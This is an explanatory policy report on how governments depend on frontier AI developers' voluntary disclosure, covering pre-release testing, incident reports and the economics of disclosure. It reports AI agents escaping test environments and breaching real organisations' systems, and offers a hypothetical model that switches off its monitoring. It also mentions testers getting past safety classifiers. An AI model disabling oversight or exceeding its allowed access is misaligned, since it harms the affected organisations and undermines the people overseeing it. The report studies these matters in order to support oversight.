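# Dependence of AI governance on frontier developers' voluntary cooperation and disclosure

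## What governments learn from frontier AI developers, and how

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments want to know what these models can do before something goes wrong, because a very capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or might act against the wishes of the people running it. The companies hold most of the relevant information. Laws now require them to disclose some of it, but they share much of the rest with governments and the public voluntarily and could stop doing so.

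In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text they have not seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The acceleration began in February 2026, but outsiders could not calculate it from these data until about nine months later, and they had to rely on OpenAI's own measurements on a test made from its own code. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration", since they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

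According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers also have limited access to information about how developers test their models, how they monitor emerging risks, and how well their safeguards work. In 2025, outsiders learned from the developers' own announcements that several companies could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their danger thresholds.

Outsiders have even less evidence about internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. When a model is public, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and rivals compare it with their own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model produces no such signals, so regulators cannot establish for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses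 them for. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Some internal models, including "helpful-only" versions built to comply with every request, also run with fewer safeguards than any customer would get.

Outsiders learn about developers' internal use of AI largely from the developers themselves, and have little other data to compare with the developers' figures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such disclosures. Anthropic reported that its staff became on average four times as productive with its model Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reported that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail, with measures of how much the company's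 staff use AI agents, how researchers divide their time and how many experiments they run.

Outsiders also need developers' cooperation to learn about failures. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have done this without the company's agreement.

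### Four instruments

Governments get information from frontier developers in four main ways. One is a testing agreement, under which a developer gives a government body access to a model, often before release, so that the body can examine it for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre, called CAISI until October 2026 and CAISSI since. Anthropic and OpenAI have given both bodies non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. The testers found ways to get past the classifiers, and Charnock and colleagues report that the results were used to strengthen safeguards.

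Developers send incident reports to regulators after something has gone wrong, such as a serious security breach or an injury that a model has caused. California, New York and the European Union all require these reports, with deadlines that vary from hours to days. A regulator that relies on them learns about the accident but, as Kwon and Casper observe, not about the ordinary operations that led up to it.

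A model card is a public document that a developer releases alongside a new model, describing the model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. Longer ones are called system cards. For a government without its own testing institute, the card may be the most detailed account of a model it ever gets.

A public commitment is a promise, and information comes later, if the developer reports whether it kept that promise. The most detailed commitments are companies' safety policies, which specify the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's policy, for instance, the company is to halt development when a model reaches the "Critical" level until the specified safeguards are in place. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level. Outside assessments of whether companies follow their policies remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report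 2026*, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

### Three meanings of "voluntary"

People who write about AI policy call a good deal of this "voluntary", a word that covers three rather different legal situations.

Some arrangements between governments and developers impose no legal duty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that AISI cannot compel a developer to disclose anything and that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. The framework for evaluating advanced models that the White House said it had finalised in August 2026 is also voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing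 framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, so the public could not tell what participating companies would be agreeing to.

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act impose binding obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but companies can choose how to meet them. They may sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which the European Commission calls an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance. If a company signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that opts out of a chapter must still meet the obligations that chapter covers, but loses this easier way of showing that it does.

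In the remaining situation, the developer has a legal duty, but only the developer can check whether it has been fulfilled. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's similar RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The regulator gets the summary without the test data behind it, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either statute for verifying what a company writes. California protects employees who report concerns, but this is a partial check that depends on an employee recognising a problem and taking the risk of reporting it.

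That finding fits poorly with the title of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to such laws by Ziosi and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. A government that regulates too early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave society exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design and disclose their own risk management and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. This account is closer to the finding than the title suggests, because the guide also says that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The state already relies on companies' disclosures, but much of the capacity to verify them has yet to be built.

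If developers became less willing to cooperate, the damage would differ by jurisdiction. A developer can stop working with AISI without breaking any law. In the EU, it would still have to comply with the AI Act, regardless of its view of the Code. In California, it would still have to file its summaries but could include less and less in them.

### Four points of reliance

How much an instrument depends on the developer is better judged by which decisions it leaves to the company than by its legal label alone. Four decisions matter: whether to take part, what to cover, when to act and whether to tell the truth.

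A hypothetical company, Northlight, finishes training a model in January. In February its engineers begin using the model to write code and run experiments. In April the model switches off a monitoring program to finish a task sooner, and an engineer notices. Northlight gives AISI access in late May, two weeks before it releases the model and publishes a model card.

AISI could test the model because Northlight chose to take part. If the company had withheld it, the institute would have known, but Rost points out that no mechanism requires anyone to report such a refusal to Parliament or the public.

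Northlight also chose what to disclose. It gave the institute the version it planned to sell, but its engineers use another version that refuses fewer requests and has permission to change the company's own code. The model card does not mention this internal version. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively", so Northlight can judge for itself whether use by a few dozen engineers counts.

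Disclosure can also come late. Northlight's staff had relied on the model for three months before AISI saw it, and two weeks leave the testers little time to find a problem and the company even less to fix it. Delay can also build up through small changes, because a developer sets its own criteria for when a changed model requires a new disclosure to the state. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, even though the company could class each adjustment as immaterial.

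The April episode tests Northlight's honesty. Northlight can describe what happened in its model card or call it a minor software fault, and the log needed to check its account is on its own servers. An engineer who misread the log in good faith would mislead the public just as badly, but a cooperative company would want to correct the mistake.

Outsiders would notice some of developers' choices about cooperation much sooner than others. An institute knows when it has received no model, but it can recognize a narrower test or a later invitation only if it knows what the company could have offered, and it may never discover a false statement. Legislators can most easily make participation mandatory, and they can set deadlines. Coverage and truthfulness are harder to legislate for, because a regulator has to know that a system exists before it can ask the right questions about it.

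### Assumption-based planning

Any plan that depends on other people's behaviour carries this kind of risk. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for dealing with it, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. The Army had been preparing for the next thirty years largely by extending current trends, which become poor predictors when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed that planners start from their existing plan and identify the assumptions it depends on.

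The planners first list the plan's assumptions, which Dewar and colleagues define as assertions about some characteristic of the future that underlie an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans. Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing" in a later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*. Next, the planners set a time horizon and look for plausible events within it that would break an assumption. For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, they identify signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption weakening, shaping actions, which help it hold, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

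Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging actions with the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. Hedging is harder to think about because the planner has to treat a possible failure as though it had already happened and plan again from there.

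Writing down an assumption can be useful even when it proves correct. In 1987 Dewar and his colleagues found that a proposed military doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The United States did keep its lead, but writing the assumption down still led the planners to change the doctrine to address the importance of keeping that lead.

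Dewar and colleagues write that nothing in the short term can prove that the method works, and that its results are only as good as the insight of the people who use it. They also warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not be the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. A government cannot take that for granted when an AI developer supplies the information.

Rost concludes that AISI's accountability arrangements assume cooperation and contain no provision for an adversarial developer. In Dewar's terms that is a load-bearing assumption, and the other instruments share it in varying degrees. It can be put in one sentence:

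> Until the end of 2028, the frontier developers that now share information about their most capable models with governments and the public will keep sharing it truthfully, in enough detail and early enough for others to act on it, even where no authority could force them to or check what they say.

The end date is a judgement. The period includes March 2028, by which OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher. Such a system could do much of its work out of public view.

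The assumption that developers will cooperate voluntarily fails for a particular developer when the company refuses to take part, leaves out something material, delivers information too late or knowingly misleads, and a government or the public then has to make a decision without information it had counted on. This applies only to models at or near the frontier. The assumption fails for AI governance as a whole when governments have to change their plans because enough developers do this, or because the developer with the most capable model does. A late model card does not count as a failure if no one had to make a decision without it. Honest mistakes do not count either, nor do refusals to publish trade secrets that no governance instrument relies on.

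If a developer doesn't share a model before release, AISI can't test it beforehand, whatever the developer's motive. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays a report in the Telegraph. Even a developer willing to cooperate with AISI might have complied with the request, leaving the institute without a model to test.

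## Why developers share information, and what makes them stop

The American request of 2026 shows that a government can cut off information that companies were willing to share. Usually, though, a company decides for itself whether to share, weighing what it would gain against what it could lose.

Developers that share information can get expert help, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when government testers worked on their classifiers. Openness can also attract customers and recruits, and it helps a company stay on good terms with governments, which are also customers. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals for classified use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain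 risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. That dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about disclosure, but it illustrates what can happen when a company falls out with a government. A company may also hope that openness now will lead to less restrictive laws later.

But testing takes staff time and can delay a release. Rivals may learn from a published result how a model works or how far ahead its developer is, which is why OpenAI hesitated over its prediction-error figures. A written finding that a model is dangerous could later become evidence in a lawsuit, and some findings reflect badly on the developer.

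Companies can also be penalized for withholding information. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. The paper's analysis depends on the net cost, meaning whether disclosing or concealing information costs the company more.

### Why silence can give a company away

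In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller might reveal everything it knows even when no law requires it. Suppose a company knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The company can prove that value at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Buyers know that the company has this information.

If every such company kept quiet, buyers would assume an average product and put each one at 0.5. Every company above 0.5 would then do better to publish. Buyers would realise that the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5 and put them at 0.25, which would give those above 0.25 a reason to publish. The next estimate would be 0.125, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the result, only the worst type stays undisclosed.

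A regulator dealing with companies like these would hardly need disclosure laws, because it could treat every missing test result as the worst possible one. Real companies depart from the model in several ways. Kartik and colleagues note that economists usually justify the model's rule against lying by assuming that others can verify the evidence and that a company caught lying faces a large penalty. The officials who receive developers' summaries of internal risk under SB 53 have no such way to check them.

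Publishing also has to be free. Suppose it costs the company 0.1 on the same scale. Every company below 0.2 then stays silent, and buyers assume the silent ones average 0.1. A company at exactly 0.2 would gain 0.1 by publishing, which only covers the cost, so it has no reason to publish.

Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player held private information and another had to guess it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Officials who oversee a handful of AI companies may seldom find out what a silent company knew, so they would get little of this feedback.

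### When outsiders cannot tell what a company knows

People may withhold information even when disclosure would be free and honest and their audience is suspicious. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the company's share price without changing its future earnings. One of his explanations is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with a poor forecast can then pass for one with none, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

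The size of the effect is easy to work out for the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company holds evidence about its product. If it does, it publishes any figure above some threshold *t* and hides any figure below it. Outsiders who hear nothing have to average over two possibilities. The company may have no evidence, in which case their best guess is still 0.5, or it may be hiding a figure between 0 and *t*, in which case their best guess is *t*/2. Writing *p* for the chance that the company holds evidence, their estimate after silence is:

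> [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. With *p* at 0.5, the equation reduces to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* is about 0.41. A company with evidence therefore hides the worst 41% of possible results. About 71% of silent companies have no evidence to hide, and the other 29% are worth only about 0.21 on average. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, so they rationally value every silent company at 0.41.

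The threshold falls as outsiders become surer that the company knows something. It is 0.24 when *p* is 90% and 0.09 when *p* is 99%, and at certainty the original result returns. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye assumed that some investors could find out whether a company had received information. The company could hide less when investors were more likely to know. This suggests that a fairly modest power for an AI regulator, the right to know which tests a developer has run, could considerably increase disclosure even without the right to see the results.

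### Dangerous-capability findings

Tests for dangerous capabilities fit Dye's case closely. Outsiders often do not know whether a developer has tested a model for a particular danger, and they may not know that an internal model exists. In Dye's model the chance of holding evidence is fixed, but a developer can lower it by choosing not to test. A company that expects an unwelcome result from testing its model's skill with pathogens could delay the test and truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem.

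Developers sometimes fail to disclose a problem because they have not recognised it themselves. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside observer in June could not have told from OpenAI's silence whether the company had missed the problem or was covering it up.

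Disclosing a dangerous capability can also please some audiences and alarm others. A model that can break into a well-defended network alarms a regulator but may impress an investor or a defence ministry. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng analyse this kind of divided audience in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They consider a risk-averse company that does not know whether its listener wants a high figure or a low one. Publishing an extreme figure is a gamble, because one kind of listener will love it and the other will hate it. If the company stays silent, listeners group it with companies at both extremes, and either kind gives it a similar, middling valuation. Companies with extreme results therefore keep quiet, while those with moderate results publish. Consistent with this, Bond and Zeng note that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked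 ones are the most likely.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a run of reassuring, middling test results is weak evidence about the models a company has said nothing about. But developers may not behave this way. A company may know which audience it is addressing, particularly in a confidential report to a regulator, and then Bond and Zeng's reason for silence no longer applies.

Developers may also have reason to hide how old their test results are. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* considers disclosure of the age of evidence rather than its quality. When certifying an observation's age is costly, holders of fresh observations certify them and holders of stale ones don't, so outsiders can't tell the stale ones apart. A developer that tested a model last week has good reason to give the date, whereas one that tested it three months ago and has adjusted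 it many times since would rather say only that it has been tested.

### The threat of regulation

One reason companies may make a habit of openness before any law requires it is to head off such a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), a paper on pollution, modelled companies that restrain themselves for this reason.

In the model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. If it does, the companies and the public lobby against each other and a rule results. Finally, the companies produce and sell. Companies can exploit the public's cost of obtaining a law. If a law would be worth 10 to the public and fighting for it would cost 4, voluntary measures worth 6 are enough to keep the public from lobbying.

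If the fight would cost 10 or more, the public will not start it, and the companies need to offer nothing. As political action gets harder and the threat fades, voluntary effort should shrink and eventually stop. Effort can also collapse if organising costs so little that a law looks unavoidable. Matching the law voluntarily may then cost companies more than fighting it, and they may give up on restraint until the law arrives.

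Maxwell and colleagues looked for evidence in data on 17 toxic chemicals that US companies were free to release. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They fell further, relative to industrial output, in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation. In 1991 the federal environmental agency asked companies to cut their releases of these chemicals voluntarily. Over the next three years releases fell by 42%, compared with 22% for other chemicals that companies had to report. The pattern supports the theory, but other causes are possible. Critics also accused the agency of overstating the programme's results.

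The theory is less reassuring for AI disclosure than for this case. A law had required the chemical companies to report their releases since 1987, so the public could see whether voluntary cuts were real, but with AI the reporting itself is voluntary. The model also applies only if voluntary measures are binding, for example because a company has built them into its factories, whereas an AI developer can stop sharing test results at short notice.

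When the first figures on toxic releases came out in 1989, the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, and those whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Disclosure can also help the public campaign for laws. A developer that wants to forestall regulation might therefore prefer a visible safety measure to a frank report on the dangers that make it necessary.

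The threat of regulation has faded more in some places and on some subjects than on others. President Trump rejected the calls for AI regulation that followed the industry leaders' statements of September 2026 and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access than before, although a simple reading of the theory predicts that American developers would lose interest in voluntary testing. They may have expected the politics to change, or had other motives. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) notes that such agreements are common even where the threat of regulation is weak, so forestalling a law cannot be the whole explanation.

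### Competition

Competition affects disclosure by leaving companies less time for testing and by making what they publish more useful to their rivals.

The best-documented cases of shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and faster testing is not always worse. But unless methods have improved a great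 deal, a week of testing will not reveal a danger that previously took two months to find.

Competition does not always speed up a release. Google faced heavy pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed targets in June and mid-July. Engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on the company's neglect of coding abilities. Nolan gives no indication that Google used the extra weeks for safety tests or cut tests short to make up the time.

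In the worked example, if each disclosure gives rivals something worth 0.1 to the company, the threshold for silence rises from 0.41 to about 0.52, and the company hides more than half of its possible results. Kartik and colleagues find that when companies lose something by disclosing, each has less reason to speak if others reveal more about the same question. A company at the new threshold knows that its result is better than its silence suggests, but it expects other companies' evidence to move the audience towards the truth anyway, so it can stay silent and avoid the loss.

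Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior staff from several developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that money already committed increases the pressure. They cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and the company was preparing to list its shares. With bills of that size, voluntarily waiting a few weeks for an outside test is expensive. Some companies' safety policies even include rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

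Rivalry can also support restraint, at least in theory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The threat that both will race later can give each a reason to hold back now. In practice, this threat works only if each company would notice the other speeding up, and internal models are easy to hide. Honest disclosure would therefore help the companies restrain each other, as well as helping governments.

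On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed. Within a week, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors that would reduce the value of the subscriptions.

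The plaintiffs argue that companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Huamani reports that they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. On that account, a developer could keep giving models to AISI and publishing test results without any risk from this suit. The risk is to conversations between companies, for instance about a flaw they have all found or a test they might all adopt. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

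A model by Maxwell and colleagues supports the companies' side. In it, companies that cannot coordinate restrain themselves less, because each hopes to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. They conclude that prosecuting such coordination would, under certain conditions, leave both companies and the public worse off. The argument applies only partly to AI. The chemical companies in the model agree to clean up their production, while a deal to develop AI more slowly would hold back the product itself, which is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. An agreement on common safety tests, with no limit on pace, would fit the model better.

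### Changes of leadership

Much of what developers share depends on the judgement of a few executives, so a new chief executive could in principle stop the sharing without breaking any legally enforceable promise. However, the two best-known upheavals at frontier developers offer little evidence that this has happened.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, with a largely new board. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, even directors with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive depended on what he chose to tell them, and a government institute without that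 power is in a weaker position.

The crisis did not visibly reduce what OpenAI told outsiders. The company published the first version of its safety policy a month later, and in August 2024 it agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release. The hurried tests of GPT-4o also came after Altman's return, but the reporting attributes the hurry to a launch date. Several discontented safety staff left during 2024 and criticised the company publicly, but this is not evidence that OpenAI had begun to withhold test results from governments.

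The change of leadership at Google DeepMind was more orderly. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. He answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, but the company disputed this. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu promised that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and called for "absolute intention and velocity".

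Neither Nolan nor Axios reports any effect on Google's safety disclosures. The change does affect how much weight to give Hassabis's support a month later for the direction of Amodei's proposal, because he no longer ran the unit that would have to slow down. But keeping the same leader does not guarantee that a company will keep its commitments. In February 2025, while Hassabis was still in charge of DeepMind, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

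### The case that cooperation is sturdy

Developers have continued to volunteer damaging information. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done in the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents while it was competing fiercely for customers and preparing to sell shares.

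The theory can accommodate this. Kartik and colleagues find that when concealment costs more than disclosure, the effect of other companies' openness reverses, and each disclosure encourages the next. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 for hiding evidence lowers the threshold for silence from 0.41 to about 0.32. A company at the new threshold has a worse result than its silence suggests. It expects other companies' evidence to lower the audience's opinion towards the truth, so it has less to gain by hiding its own. Once OpenAI had shown that agents could escape from a test environment, people were bound to ask whether Claude had done the same. A manager who expects bad news to come out anyway may also prefer to release it first. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosing can by itself lead companies to publish unfavourable news.

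However, these incidents were unusually hard to hide because the agents had entered other organisations' systems, and any of those organisations might have noticed and spoken up. A worrying result from a test on a model kept inside the company carries no such risk. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore good evidence that developers will admit failures that others could discover, but much weaker evidence that they will admit failures that others could not.

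In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which may be the strongest sign that developers will keep sharing information. An evaluator with that access could see which tests a company had run and which it had put off, so the company could no longer hide a bad result by acting as if there were no result. But until a contract or a law secures the arrangement, the company can end it, and it would have the most reason to do so when the evaluator was about to find a problem.

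## Government testing of models before release

Government testing is the only one of the four instruments that lets people outside the company examine the model themselves, but they still depend on the developer for access and for much of what makes a test informative.

### What testers need from a developer

A test that AISI reported in December 2026 illustrates most of these needs. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network (or "cyber range"), to find out whether a model could break into a well-defended system without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

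Testers need early notice because a good test takes far longer to build than to run. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range. The institute's chief, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer. A developer that describes a coming model's likely skills helps testers judge how hard the next test has to be.

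The model submitted for testing should also be close to its final form. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and each round can add skills or change what the model refuses to do, so results from an early version may not hold for the one customers get. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the company little time to fix what testers find. American officials still reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

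To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to attack a network, they can't tell whether it could have succeeded. They also need the ordinary version to find out how easily someone could get past the safeguards. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and cautioned that the results do not reflect public use. Testing without safeguards also carries risks. During AISI's tests in July 2026, models with internet access and their safeguards off took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

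A model may do badly if testers give it unsuitable tools or too little computing time. The developer knows which settings work, so its engineers can help testers get the model's best performance. The developer also controls how many copies of an unreleased model testers can run at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and the model took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy. Twelve runs of that length would not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at the same time.

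Some dangerous abilities appear only in long runs. GPT-6 Astra's median time to success was 42.6 hours, so testers who stopped each run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes. Testers also need time to catch their own mistakes, such as the misconfiguration in this case that gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Finally, testers need permission to publish. Companies have legitimate reasons to remove details that could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, but they can also remove embarrassing findings. On 30 November 2026 the British MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluator's judgement that the missing parts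 would not change its conclusions.

Even a tester with all of this cannot stop a release, because the developer decides whether to launch. If AISI finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer, warn other parts of government and, where it has permission, inform the public.

### Agreements from 2023 to 2026

Government testing of this kind began with a political promise in November 2023, when leading developers agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park to work with governments on testing their models before and after release, and the UK set up its AI Safety Institute. The promise was vague about which models would be tested, how early and on what terms. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind among the leading developers had given the institute anything close to pre-release access.

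The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, obtained more definite terms in August 2024, when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI, and in May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

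These agreements made access more routine by establishing contacts, procedures and confidentiality rules, but they did not make it compulsory. The wider set of American agreements also did not secure the UK's position. AISI mostly tests models from American companies, which have to consider what their own government wants.

### The American order of June 2026

The White House cancelled a planned order on advanced AI in May 2026, but President Trump signed one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It deals mostly with protecting government computers and critical infrastructure, and Section 3 covers the testing of new models.

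Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials. Because the threshold covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had modest hacking skills would fall below it.

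Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot work out whether a model is covered, though officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". If a company submits nothing, the public cannot tell whether it withheld a covered model or had none. By Dye's reasoning, this makes it easier for companies to submit nothing.

Section 3(b) requires officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners would get early access so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

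The 30-day period for government access is a maximum, counted back from the release to partners rather than the public release. Suppose Northlight, a hypothetical developer, plans to give a model to several banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. It could give the government access from 1 September, or wait until 28 September, three days before the partners receive the model, and still comply with the order. The order sets no period for government access before internal use begins, so Northlight's own engineers might have been using the model since the spring.

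Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models, so officials cannot use that section to require approval before a launch. But this limit applies only to section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Congress could also still require testing, as several bills would. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

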